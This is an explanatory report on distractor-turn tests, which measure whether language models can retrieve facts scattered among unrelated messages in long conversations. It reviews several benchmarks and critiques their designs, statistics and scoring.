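# Distractor turns as a test of whether language models can retrieve scattered facts from long conversations

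## What a distractor-turn test is

A distractor-turn test measures whether a conversational AI system can answer a question when the facts it needs are scattered among unrelated messages in a long conversation. The tester puts each fact in a separate message, adds messages irrelevant to the answer, and ends with a question that requires several of the facts. The score is usually the share of questions the system answers correctly, and the figure of interest is how much that share falls when the irrelevant messages are added.

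In this report, a turn is one message by the user or the assistant. An evidence turn contains a fact needed for the answer, and a distractor turn does not. Chitchat, or casual talk unrelated to the task, is generally the weakest distractor. A similar distractor shares words, names or subject matter with the evidence but does not help with the answer.

The practical worry is easy to state. A customer gives an order number at the start of a support chat, wanders off into small talk and product questions, and dozens of turns later asks something that depends on the number. *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026) sorted a model's failures in conversations of different lengths. Failure to recall a needed turn accounted for 23.5% of the errors at 8 turns and 35.9% at 32 turns. (These are shares of the errors, so they leave open how often the model erred in the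 first place.)

### How a model receives a conversation

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. By default, it carries nothing over from one reply to the next. Each request is "independent and stateless", according to OpenAI's programming guide *Conversation state*, so the application resends the earlier messages, including the model's replies, with each new one. OpenAI can also store the history on its servers, but it still bills the earlier tokens as input. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the same process. The model therefore processes the whole conversation again each time the user sends a message.

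The context window limits how much text fits into one request. It covers the input, the output and any reasoning tokens (the working text that some models generate before they answer). Anthropic's models in 2026 have windows of 200,000 or one million tokens. As a conversation nears the limit, the application may drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, a step that Anthropic calls compaction. If the application has dropped the message with the order number, the model cannot find it, and a wrong answer is no evidence about the model's ability to search its context.

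A memory system, by contrast, is software that stores the conversation outside the model and passes selected parts back. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a language model first turns the raw conversation into short entries by rewriting, summarising or extracting. The software stores these entries, and when a question arrives, a search fetches the ones that seem relevant. *Reproducing LightMem* (2026) compares this with a simpler design that stores the raw turns and searches them directly, which preserves the original wording but depends more on the search.

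"Retrieval" therefore has two meanings in this field. It can mean that a model reads the full history and finds a fact in its own context, or that a memory system's separate search component finds the fact before the model reads anything. A memory system can lose a fact at more points. The rewriting step may omit or garble it, the search may miss it, or the model may receive it and fail to use it. The user sees the same bad answer in each case, so can't tell from it which step failed.

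### The dinner example

Suppose a user mentions three things in three separate messages: Ana is coming to dinner on Friday, Ana cannot eat nuts, and the budget is 60 dollars for four people. Then the user asks for a menu for Friday. A correct menu contains no nuts and feeds four for 60 dollars or less.

The question does not name Ana. The model has to connect Friday with Ana and Ana with nuts, then fit the result to the budget. Combining facts into one answer is called integration, and a model can fail at it even after finding every fact. If the user had asked what to cook for Ana, the message about Friday would not be an evidence turn, because the answer would not depend on it.

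In this example, a model that fails to retrieve the message about nuts may still pass by luck if it proposes tomato soup and roast chicken. A tester can make this less likely by choosing facts that a sensible default answer would violate, such as an allergy to tomatoes and chicken. A model may also pass because it already knows the answer from its training data. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) avoids this by inserting invented facts about fictional characters into a long text condensed from Balzac's novels.

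The tester then adds twelve turns of chitchat about a football match, made up of six user messages and a reply to each. These six exchanges can go before the facts, after them, or between them. If they go between the facts, three exchanges follow the message about Ana's visit and three follow the one about nuts. The version without chitchat is a control, called the evidence-only condition because the model sees the evidence without distractors. In the counts below, every user message before the final question gets one reply.

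| Layout | Turns, including the question | Turns between the question and: visit / nuts / budget | Turns between first and last fact | Changes of topic | Model's replies in the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chitchat | 7 | 5 / 3 / 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Chitchat before the facts | 19 | 5 / 3 / 1 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Chitchat between the facts | 19 | 17 / 9 / 1 | 15 | 4 | 9 |
| Chitchat after the facts | 19 | 17 / 15 / 13 | 3 | 2 | 9 |

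Putting chitchat before the facts doesn't change how far each fact is from the question, so distance can't explain a drop in score in that layout. In the other columns, a drop has several possible causes.

### What changes when chitchat is added

Adding those twelve turns can change at least six things:

- The total length of the text that the model reads.
- The distance between each fact and the question.
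- The position of the facts within the whole text. This is separate from distance: with chitchat before the facts, the message about nuts stays three turns from the question but moves from turn 3 of 7 to turn 15 of 19.
- The number of topic changes.
- The similarity of the surrounding text to the evidence. Football has little in common with Ana's dinner, while talk about the menu at her sister's wedding has a good deal.
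- The number of the model's own replies in the history. In a live conversation these can matter in odd ways, since a reply such as "I'll avoid nuts" puts a second copy of the fact into the text, and a mistaken reply puts in a false one.

"Chitchat" also covers several kinds of text. *MT-OSC* (2026) used three: repeats of earlier turns, turns containing only filler such as "Um", and new turns on the subject of the conversation that the task did not require. Whether text that resembles the evidence does the most harm depends on the system. *MINTEval* (2026) placed one, three or five irrelevant sentences between the facts of very simple synthetic stories. Scores generally fell as the number rose, whether the model read the whole text or relied on a search. They fell most steeply when a search-based system was used and the added sentences came from novels, which looked nothing like the facts.

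A test that compares only the first and third rows of the table changes all six things at once. It can show that the padded conversation is harder, but not which of the six changes are responsible. Running more conversations doesn't help, because length, distance and the rest rise together in every one.

To separate the causes, a test has to hold some of them fixed. In *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2024) kept the length constant and varied only the spacing of ten relevant items, from adjacent to evenly spread. Performance on a code-completion task varied by 20 to 30% with the spacing. The same method works for chat, though the size of the effect may not carry over, because their material was tables, program documentation and encyclopedia passages.

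Removing distractors also shortens the text, which raises the same problem in reverse. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) shortened collections of documents from about 131,000 to 47,000 tokens by removing either misleading passages or random ones. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, improved by nearly the same amount either way, so most of the gain came from the shorter input. A tester who had removed only misleading passages would probably have attributed the gain to their removal.

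Changing the number of facts a question needs doesn't isolate a single cause either. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) point out that adding facts to their recall task also changes the length of the text and the distance to the question. A drop in accuracy from one-fact to three-fact questions could come from any of these three changes.

### Why needing several facts magnifies small losses

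If the system finds each needed fact with probability $p$, independently of the others, it finds all $k$ of them with probability $p^k$. For the three dinner facts, $p = 0.95$ gives $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$, and $p = 0.90$ gives $0.90^3 \approx 0.73$. A drop of five percentage points on each fact therefore lowers the chance of finding all three by about thirteen points. With ten facts, the same drop lowers the chance of finding them all from about 60% to 35%.

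So a system that looks nearly perfect on single facts can do rather badly on questions that combine them, and a distractor that slightly lowers accuracy on each fact can noticeably lower the final score. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to memory systems. It adds that errors also compound when software interprets one stored fact repeatedly, since each pass can corrupt it.

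The calculation depends on independence, a strong assumption. Ravulapalli and Chadha give the limits that hold without it. The chance of finding every fact is at most the chance of finding the hardest single fact, and at least one minus the sum of the individual failure rates. In 100 dinner conversations with $p = 0.95$, the model misses each of the three facts five times. If it never misses more than one fact in the same conversation, 15 conversations fail and success is 85%. If it misses all three facts in the same five conversations, success is 95%. At $p = 0.90$ the range is 70% to 90%.

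These ranges overlap, so single-fact recall could fall from 95% to 90% while success on the whole question rose from 85% to 90%, if the failures became more concentrated in the same questions. This is unlikely to happen often, but the tester can't rule it out from single-fact scores and has to score the combined question directly.

A model that misses one fact is likely to miss neighbouring facts too, because retrieval can depend heavily on where a fact appears in the text. In *Multi Needle in a Haystack*, Gola (2024) hid one, three or ten "secret pizza ingredients" in a long text and asked GPT-4 to list them. In one run with ten ingredients and 24,800 tokens, the model returned only the last four in the text. If failures had been independent and equally likely at every position, four retrieved ingredients would have been the last four only once in 210 times. One run is weak evidence, but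 GPT-4 also tended to miss early facts across Gola's longer texts.

In a memory system, the same search has to find all the facts. *MemTrace* (2026) describes a recurring error in which the search returns an entry about the main event but misses the companion fact that completes the answer. A search for "menu for Friday" could easily match the message about Ana's visit on Friday but miss "Ana cannot eat nuts", which shares no words with the query. If the search returns a fixed number of entries, each entry about football takes a place that one of the facts could have had.

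A model can find all the facts and still answer incorrectly. When Gola also asked GPT-4 for the first letter of each ingredient, about the simplest reasoning one could add, it scored lower than when it only had to list the ingredients. $p^k$ is therefore better treated as an estimate of the highest final score a model can get without lucky guesses.

### Origins, and another use of the term

Researchers were mixing chitchat into task dialogues before anyone used it to test long contexts. *Adding Chit-Chat to Enhance Task-Oriented Dialogues* (Sun, Moon and colleagues, 2021) introduced ACCENTOR, 23,800 dialogues about tasks such as booking hotels, with casual remarks added to make the assistant more engaging. Human judges preferred the augmented versions. Sun and colleagues attached the remarks to the beginning or end of the assistant's existing replies, so the number of turns stayed the same.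 In the larger part of the data, the candidate remarks averaged under nine tokens, which is too short to make a fact hard to find. FusedChat, a later dataset listed in *Chitchat as Interference* (Stricker and Paroubek, 2024), placed whole chitchat exchanges before or after the task, as in two of the dinner layouts.

Distractor-turn tests also descend from long-context tests. In June 2023, LMSYS Org's *How Long Can Open-Source LLMs Truly Promise on Context Length?* presented a task in which a user discusses one topic after another, then asks what the first topic was. Each topic took up 400 to 600 tokens. MPT-7B-storywriter, an open model with an advertised window of 84,000 tokens, barely reached 50% accuracy at 16,000. The later topics already served as distractors, but the model had to retrieve only one item, always from the start of the conversation.

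The better-known test came that November, when Greg Kamradt (2023), in *Needle In A Haystack*, released code that hides one fact, the needle, in a long unrelated text, the haystack, and asks the model for it. In *LLM Context Length Testing*, he charts GPT-4's results at 15 text lengths from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, with the fact placed at 15 depths in each. At the larger lengths, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 began to miss facts placed between 10% and 50% of the way down. He tested Claude 2.1 at 35 lengths and 35 depths, and its accuracy fell progressively as the text grew towards 200,000 tokens. Both models are long out of date, but the grid of length against depth remained in use, and Gola's pizza test of March 2024 extended the code to several facts. The extended code still didn't include conversation, which later designs such as the GoodAI benchmark add by interleaving several tasks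 in one live chat.

"Distractor turn" has a second, unrelated meaning. *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a user message that tries to draw a restricted chatbot away from its permitted subject. In the paper's example, a chatbot has just booked a flight when the user asks how to get a pilot's licence, and the chatbot should decline or steer back to the booking. In a retrieval test, the chatbot may answer the distractor, and the score depends on what it can still find from earlier in the conversation. The paper reports that GPT-4 Turbo caught 74% of one set of distractors, which means it declined to engage with them.

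## Unrelated turns added to short scripted conversations

The simplest distractor-turn tests start from a short scripted conversation. The tester asks a question at the end, adds some unrelated turns, asks the same question again and compares the two scores. The whole conversation fits easily in a current model's context window, so a wrong answer can't be the result of the application dropping a fact from the model's input.

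### Why testers ask the same question twice

If a tester wrote one set of dinner conversations without chitchat and a different set with it, the second set might have harder questions. Asking the same questions in both conditions removes that difference.

Asking the same questions with and without chitchat also shows the tester which answers changed, not just the two averages. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 dinner questions correctly without chitchat and 80 with it. Ten answers could have gone from right to wrong and none the other way, or 18 could have gone from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. The averages are the same, but the second pattern could easily come from a model whose answers vary from run to run, whatever the tester adds.

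McNemar's test distinguishes these cases. It ignores every question with the same result both times and counts the rest: $b$ questions that the model got right only without the added turns, and $c$ that it got right only with them. If the added turns made no difference, each changed answer would be equally likely to land in $b$ or $c$, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, which is about 0.002 for 10 against 0 and 0.08 for 18 against 8. For larger counts, testers often use the approximation

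$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c},$$

which exceeds 3.84 by chance about 5% of the time.

Even a significant result doesn't show which of the six changes made the padded version harder.

### Where the added turns go

One early benchmark, *MT-Eval* (Kwan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), roughly separated two of those causes. It gave models a document followed by six instructions about it, each adding a constraint to the ones before. It then inserted one, three or six turns from logs of real chats, either before the document or between the document and the instructions. A turn here is a user message and its reply. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10.

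| Model | No added turns | Six before the document | Six between document and instructions | Between minus before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7.79 | 7.65 | 7.97 | +0.32 |
| Vicuna-13B | 6.62 | 5.89 | 5.56 | −0.33 |
| Qwen-14B | 6.30 | 6.18 | 5.17 | −1.01 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.53 | 6.83 | 6.08 | −0.75 |
| Mixtral | 6.90 | 6.89 | 6.33 | −0.56 |

The last column is the most informative because the two placements differ mainly in whether the added turns separate the document from the instructions. Both add the same number of turns from the same source, so the model reads about the same amount of text either way. Four of the five models did worse when the added turns came between the document and the instructions.

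Comparing only the "between" scores with the original ones would have mixed the effect of the chat's placement with the effect of extra text. Vicuna lost 1.06 points with the chat in between, but it lost 0.73 even when the chat came before the document. Qwen lost 1.13 points with the chat in between and only 0.12 with it before the document, so placement accounts for nearly all of Qwen's loss.

Kwan and colleagues attribute the losses to distance. That is plausible, but placing chat in the middle also changes the topic and leaves the document at the start of the text. The ratings are also rather noisy. GPT-4's ratings on this task had a rank correlation of 0.52 with human judges' ratings, so differences of 0.2 or 0.3 points mean little. The models tested date from 2023 and have all since been replaced.

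The task also involved one document, with the accumulating instructions kept together at the end, so no model had to collect facts from separate places in the conversation. The result therefore concerns losing track of one early item, and it may understate the difficulty of keeping track of several.

An unrelated turn at the start of a conversation can also change how a model answers without making it forget anything. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025) put a question from another field before a series of related questions. The factual score rose from 17.68% to 20.48%, and the hallucination score rose from 3.82% to 4.81%. A test that counted only correct facts would have shown the improvement but missed the increase in hallucination.

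### Whose replies are in the history

The added turns include replies as well as user messages. Kwan and colleagues tested how much the source of the replies matters by running the same conversations with two histories, one with the model's own earlier replies and one with correct replies that GPT-4 wrote and people checked.

The difference was largest in tasks where the model had to keep applying something from the first turn. Mixtral scored 3.21 with its own replies and 7.11 with correct ones. The other three open models gained between 2.0 and 2.7 points, while GPT-4, which already made few mistakes, gained 0.18. On separate questions about a single document, no model gained more than 0.2.

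Correct replies remove errors that the model might otherwise build on, but they also serve as worked examples, so we can't attribute the whole gain to removing errors. Another experiment shows that bad replies reduce accuracy. Kwan and colleagues asked models to classify a document after nine earlier documents with random labels. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93% with no earlier documents to 82%, and Vicuna's fell from 75% to 28%.

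Newer models still rely on their earlier replies. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks for code using one method of analysis and later asks for a different method. The model introduced a bug by carrying over a setting from the first method, but wrote correct code when its earlier reply was left out of the history. They also took real conversations and replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary. For the four models they tested, including GPT-5.2, a GPT-5 judge often rated the resulting answers as good as or better than those based on the full history.

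A scripted test with error-free replies probably underestimates how much the same distractors hurt performance in live use, where the model also adds its own mistakes to the history.

### Reservation details scattered among chitchat

In *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (March 2026), Myung tested whether models could extract the date, time and party size of a restaurant booking from a conversation, a task closer to the dinner example. In the long version, the user gives these details in different messages, and the last message must not restate them all. An answer is correct only if all three details match exactly.

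GPT-5 wrote about 100 dialogues for each condition. Myung tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several small open models. None of the nine is current. Myung ran two further tasks in the same way. In one, the model must choose the right tool for the user's last request (weather or stock prices, for example). In the other, it must keep every answer to five sentences.

| Task | Correct, single message | Correct, many turns | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
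|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the reservation | 98.1% | 92.4% | 65 | 14 |
| Choose the tool | 99.9% | 76.3% | 212 | 0 |
| Keep to five sentences | 76.4% | 39.6% | 390 | 58 |

Myung gives the percentages and McNemar statistics for 900 pairs per task, and the counts in the last two columns follow from them. For reservations, correct answers fell from 883 to 832, a net loss of 51. The McNemar statistic is 31.65, and since $50^2/79 \approx 31.65$, 79 answers must have changed, 65 from correct to incorrect and 14 from incorrect to correct.

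The 900 pairs come from nine models answering about 100 dialogues. Different models are likely to fail on the same dialogues, so the pairs are not independent and the p-values (about $5 \times 10^{-9}$ for reservations) are too small. The splits are so lopsided that they would probably remain significant under a stricter test. The published single-message prompt also lets GPT-5 make up its own reservation, so the two halves of a pair apparently describe different bookings.

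The size of the reservation loss is also uncertain. The multi-turn scores in Myung's main results average 86.1%, not 92.4%, which would make the loss about twelve points instead of six. The 86.1% average looks more likely because accuracy was below 92.4% in all three groups into which Myung splits the conversations: 86% in those with chitchat, 85% in those where the user changes their mind and 91% in those that mention other people's bookings.

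In the chitchat group, models got the date right 91% of the time and the time and party size 97% each. If the errors were independent, models would get all three right in $0.91 \times 0.97 \times 0.97 \approx 86\%$ of cases, which matches the rate Myung observed. The combined failure rate of 14% is close to the 15% sum of the separate error rates, so a model that got one detail wrong nearly always got the other two right.

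The design doesn't support attributing the 86% to chitchat. The prompt for the single-message version already includes an instruction to add remarks about weather, food or travel "to make extraction harder", so the baseline isn't limited to evidence. The long versions add corrections and competing bookings as well as chitchat, and one conversation can contain all three. Myung reports no score for conversations that spread the details over several turns and add nothing else.

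The answer key may contain mistakes too. In the example Myung prints, the user books a table for 7 pm, mentions that a friend booked for 6 pm, and then changes the number of people. Myung lists 7 pm as the model's output and 6 pm as the correct answer. The two entries were probably swapped, but GPT-5 wrote the answers along with the dialogues, and people checked only a sample.

### Why the instruction suffered more than the facts

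The models lost track of the five-sentence limit much more often than they lost a reservation detail. On the sentence-limit task, GPT-4o fell from 96% to 63% and GPT-4o-mini from 93% to 24%, though Gemini 2.5 Flash fell only from 96% to 89%.

The final request probably explains much of the gap. A request for the reservation details tells the model what to look for. In the instruction task, the last message asks for something like the entire rise and fall of the Byzantine Empire, which invites a long answer and gives no hint that a limit applies. The model has to apply a rule that nobody has just mentioned, against its usual habit of answering such questions at length. (The task was harder from the start, too, with 76.4% correct even when the limit and the question shared a message.)

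Other evidence suggests that models can often still find an instruction they are breaking. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) gave models formatting instructions together with extra tasks, and compliance fell. Adding a closing reminder to follow all the formatting instructions above raised compliance from 67–87% to 90–100%. The reminder didn't repeat the instructions, so the models must still have been able to retrieve them. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) similarly found that a model can pass a recall check and still violate a standing rule later in a long dialogue.

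GPT-5 was instructed to keep every earlier reply in Myung's conversations within five sentences, so the history should have contained several examples of the right length. Most models followed neither the instruction nor the examples. A low score on a standing instruction is therefore weak evidence about retrieval.

Myung concludes that conversation length is not the dominant factor here, and cites a peak of 96% at ten turns. That figure belongs to the tool-selection task. The instruction results have no entry for ten turns:

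| Turns in the conversation | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept to five sentences | 40% | 28% | 38% | 15% | 29% | 25% |

Accuracy seems to decline unevenly as conversations get longer. If the speakers alternate and the user speaks both first and last, a conversation must have an odd number of turns, and at the odd lengths accuracy falls steadily, from 40% to 38%, 29% and then 25%. Myung doesn't say how many conversations each figure is based on, so the trend could be noise, but the data don't rule out an effect of length.

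### Separating extra talk from changes of mind

Myung's reservations combine corrections with extra talk. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (September 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues separated the two, using 414 tasks in mathematics, programming, database queries and tool use. The user reveals each task over several messages. In one example, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, and the model has to work out the total cost, $300.

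The original version has no interruption. A neutral version adds two user messages after the number of bags, asking how that number is used in the calculation and why it is important. In the other two versions, the user suggests two bags, then either withdraws the suggestion, which leaves the answer at $300, or confirms it, which changes the answer to $150. Each altered version adds two user messages, so the number of added turns can't explain the differences among them.

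Across eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, accuracy was 55.4% in the original version. It was 91.7% when a single message contained the whole task, so splitting the request lowered accuracy much more than any of the added turns did. The neutral questions lowered it by a further 4.4 points, an accepted change by 5.6 and a rejected change by 8.1. More than half of the loss after a rejected change would therefore have occurred if the user had only asked two neutral questions.

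The neutral questions affected some fields much more than others. Averaged by field, the published scores fell by 12 points in programming, 4 in tool use and 2 in mathematics when the questions were added, and did not change in database queries. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 88% to 58% in programming but improved slightly in mathematics. In the programming tasks, the questions were always about the name the function had to have, and a program with the wrong name failed however well it worked. That may explain part of the drop, in which case the drop is weak evidence about the effect of extra turns in general.

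These questions are not chitchat, either. They concern the very requirement that the model needs, which makes them similar distractors.

Repeating the distractors lowered accuracy further. For the four models in the main analysis of longer dialogues, four pairs of neutral questions lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, and four rejected proposals lowered it by 20.8 points. In 59.6% of the new errors after a rejected proposal, the response contained the rejected content, so many of these errors were not failures to find a fact. GPT-5.6 Luna, for instance, calculated a worker's earnings at $0.90 per task after the user had proposed that rate and then rejected it.

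### Filler, repeats and diversions

The size of the effect also depends on the kind of turn added. *MT-OSC*, released in April 2026, inserted one or two turns into tasks that the user reveals piece by piece, and tested six models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Grok 3. Filler such as "Um" and repeats of earlier turns each lowered performance by 2.5 to 3%, while on-topic diversions lowered it by 7.88%.

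| Task | Repeated turns | Filler | Diversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 85.8% | 84.8% | 82.9% |
| Tool calls | 63.5% | 64.0% | 59.8% |
| Programming | 70.8% | 74.4% | 66.7% |
| Database queries | 67.7% | 63.1% | 57.1% |

Diversions gave the lowest score in every row, with the widest gap in database queries. This may be because related text confuses a model more than meaningless text does, but the diversions were also longer. Filler turns are about a word long, while the prompt used to generate the diversions gives a three-sentence example about booking meeting rooms. A fair comparison would need unrelated turns of the same length.

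Repeating turns lowered performance, even though a second copy of a needed fact ought to make it easier to find. Repeated turns aren't strictly distractors, because they can contain needed facts. The harm may come from the extra replies, since each added user message prompts another one, which may be a wrong guess at an unfinished task.

The scoring probably understates all these losses. On these four tasks, a conversation counts as a success if the model gives the correct answer at any point, even if it later changes its answer, so an extra turn gives the model another chance to succeed.

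### When the question needs nothing from earlier turns

Added turns can lower a score even when the model has nothing to retrieve. In Myung's tool-selection task, the last message alone determines the right tool, so every earlier turn is a distractor, yet accuracy still fell from 99.9% to 76.3%. Conversation length had no visible effect, with accuracy between 74% and 82% for conversations of 6 to 15 turns, except at ten turns, where it was 96%. Accuracy depended much more on the number of different tools involved. It was 98% with two tools, 64% with five and 71% with six.

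Part of this may be an artefact of using conversations that contain only user messages, which leaves the earlier requests unanswered when the model replies. In Myung's example, the user asks for a stock price and then for the weather in Paris, and the model picks the stock tool. Myung attributes this to too much attention to recent context, but the model may just have been answering the first question.

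*LLM Task Interference* (Gupta, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) put six exchanges from one task, all with correct replies, before a question from another task. After six news summaries, accuracy on algebra questions fell by 7.6% for GPT-4, 19.3% for Llama-2-7B and 22.6% for Mistral-7B, compared with the same questions with no history. After six film reviews, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose by 12.2%. When the final question asked whether a film review was positive, the earlier task had little effect, with a largest loss of 5.3%. The final message contained everything the model needed, so forgetting a fact cannot explain any of these losses.

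Some newer models resist irrelevant material far better. *DERELAB* (2026) measured how often an irrelevant update makes a model wrongly change its answer. On the easier problems, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer 36.2% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 15.2%, compared with 0.9% for GPT-5.1. But Chen and colleagues found losses in newer models, which suggests that this robustness doesn't extend to every kind of added turn, particularly turns that discuss something the model needs.

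Chitchat can also appear in the same message as the request. *Chitchat as Interference* adds personal stories to 488 test dialogues about travel and restaurants. In one, a user books a taxi and mentions that their crush has invited them to a birthday party. A Llama-2-7B model trained on ordinary booking dialogues delivered the requested information in 72.85% of dialogues, with or without the stories. A second version, also trained on separate chitchat exchanges, reached only 51.38%. It answered the taxi request with "I hope you have a great time!" because it had learned to produce either small talk or a booking.

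A third version trained on mixed messages succeeded in 73.2% of dialogues, about the same as the first. But human evaluators ranked its responses first 92% of the time, against 11% for the first version (ties were allowed), because they booked the taxi and also included a kind remark about the party.

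## Several tasks interleaved in one live conversation

Most of the tests described so far use conversations scripted in advance. In a live test, the model answers every message, so the history it must search later includes its own replies. Including those replies made a considerable difference in Kwan and colleagues' experiment.

Models are harder to compare in live conversations, because two models that reply differently no longer receive the same text. DynaMem-Bench, a live test from *EvalMem* (2026), handles this by fixing the facts the simulated user must reveal in each session. It also asks its questions through a read-only channel, so they don't change what a memory system has stored. BranchMemEval, from *ArborMem* (2026), interleaves three or four topics in each session but isn't fully live. After the model answers a question, the replay continues with prewritten turns, so a wrong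 answer can't affect later questions.

*AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) measured how much live testing changes the results. GPT-4.1 played a user who reveals personal facts over a long chat. Each model answered questions after its own live conversation, and again after reading a recorded one between the simulated user and GPT-4.1. A score of 0 means the model did no better than guessing, and 1 means it did as well as when it receives the facts directly. For five of the seven models other than GPT-4.1, the two scores differed by 0.015 or less. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the largest difference, scoring 0.269 live and 0.204 on the recording.

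Rankings of memory systems changed more, by up to three places out of ten. But no system's score changed by more than 0.038, so some of the changes in rank may be noise. For a plain model, a recording therefore often gives about the same result as a live conversation, at least when the user supplies all the facts.

### How the GoodAI benchmark builds its conversation

The best-known live test with interleaved tasks is GoodAI's LTM (long-term memory) Benchmark. *Beyond Prompts* (Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) describes a single conversation containing 33 tests (eleven scenarios with three repetitions each).

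In the shopping-list scenario, the user adds and removes items in six separate messages, then asks for the current list. In the spy-meeting scenario, three people send cryptic messages, and the model must then say when and where the meeting is and what to bring. For example, "When the sun is high" means noon, and a way to cross a river means a boat or something similar. Other scenarios include ordering in a restaurant and choosing the next chapter of a story.

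Each test spreads its messages over a stretch of conversation called its memory span. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues used spans of 2,000, 32,000, 120,000, 200,000 and 500,000 tokens, with the same test content each time. Software called a scheduler decides which test sends the next message:

1. Tests that could interfere with each other never run at the same time.
2. A test keeps sending messages until it ends or pauses. It can pause until a certain share of its span has passed.
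3. The scheduler then resumes a paused test that is ready to continue. It starts a new test only if no paused test is ready.
4. If no test can run, the scheduler adds filler or, for tests that are waiting for time to pass, moves the clock forward.

A user may add toothpaste to a shopping list and in the next message ask the model to call them Liam. The second message is a distractor turn for the shopping list and an evidence turn for a test about names. Unlike chitchat, it contains information the model can't safely ignore.

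The filler consists of trivia questions and their answers, which the model has to copy into a list. When testing a plain language model, the software saves money by inserting the expected reply into the history instead of asking the model for it, so the filler part of the conversation isn't really live. The tests' own messages don't get longer as the span grows, so most of the extra text at long spans must be filler.

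### What interleaving did to the scores

Castillo-Bolado and colleagues also ran each test in isolation, without other tasks or filler. The published totals are not directly comparable, because the isolated runs are scored out of 11 points and the 2,000-token run out of 10. The 2,000-token run leaves out ChapterBreak, the story scenario, because its chapters wouldn't fit.

Dividing each total by its maximum misleadingly makes Claude 3 Opus seem to improve from 75% to 78% when the tasks are interleaved. Its percentage rises because the interleaved total leaves out ChapterBreak, and Claude failed every isolated test in that scenario. The detailed results avoid this problem by allowing a comparison of the same ten scenarios. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues also exclude ChapterBreak from this comparison in their conference slides.

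| Model | Isolated, 11 scenarios | Isolated, without ChapterBreak | Interleaved, 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 75% | 83% | 78% |
| GPT-4 turbo | 72% | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 72% | 59% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 45% | 49% | 56% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 45% | 50% | 14% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 72–82% | 19% |

The range for Llama 3 70B covers every possible ChapterBreak score. All six models have since been replaced.

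Ten scenarios repeated three times make 30 tests, so each test accounts for 3.3 percentage points. Mixtral 8x22B's gain therefore amounts to about two tests, and Claude's loss to fewer than two. The drops for Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B are much too large to dismiss as a difference of one or two tests.

Claude's entire loss came from the restaurant scenario, and its average in each of the other nine was unchanged. In that scenario the model plays a customer and has to notice when the waiter brings the wrong dish. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues attribute Claude's trouble there to its habit of adding stage directions to its lines, which has little to do with retrieving scattered facts.

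GPT-4 turbo's results are odder. Its spy-meeting score fell from 100% to zero, while its shopping-list score rose from 90% to 97%. Both scenarios require the model to gather facts from several messages, and the shopping list has more of them. If the other tasks had caused GPT-4 turbo to miss facts, it should have made mistakes with the shopping list too. It also got most of the spy meetings right at a span of 120,000 tokens, where the clues were much further apart.

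The instructions may explain the difference. The interleaved conversation opens by announcing a long-term memory benchmark and asking for extremely brief answers. Spy-meeting answers get points for interpretations such as "noon" or "boat", so a terse answer that only repeats the clues would score zero. GPT-3.5 turbo, GPT-4o-mini and three memory systems also scored zero on all their spy meetings at 2,000 tokens.

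Castillo-Bolado and colleagues write that the presentation hardly differed between the two modes apart from the interleaving. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Disuse*, reran the benchmark and found more differences. Only the interleaved mode asks for very brief answers, and the two modes handle resets and waiting differently. The last two columns of the table therefore don't measure the effect of interleaving alone. The announcement may also make the test easier than ordinary use, since few people tell a chatbot that they are about to test its memory.

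Llama 3 70B failed differently, earning 5.2 of 10 points in the first repetition of the interleaved scenarios and 0.2 in each of the other two. Random failures to retrieve facts would have been spread more evenly. This may be because models tend to imitate their own earlier replies, good or bad, as Castillo-Bolado and colleagues observed. A model that listed the whole shopping list after each update often succeeded in every repetition, while a reluctant reply could lead to more reluctant replies. Or the growing conversation may have pushed the opening instructions out of the model's 8,000-token window.

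With GoodAI's memory system, the same model scored 80% on isolated tests and 69% on interleaved ones, excluding ChapterBreak. So the drop to 19% didn't happen simply because the questions were too hard for Llama 3 70B.

### When the facts no longer fit in the window

At longer spans, the conversation outgrows many models' context windows and the software cuts off the oldest part, so the benchmark begins to test something other than retrieval.

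| Model | Window in tokens | 2,000 | 32,000 | 120,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 16,384 | 47% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 65,536 | 56% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-4 turbo | 128,000 | 66% | 47% | 53% | 35% | 9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 200,000 | 78% | 61% | 67% | 46% | 31% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000,000 | 65% | 58% | 64% | 70% | 55% |
| Llama 3 70B with memory system | 8,000 | 69% | 45% | 43% | 51% | 44% |

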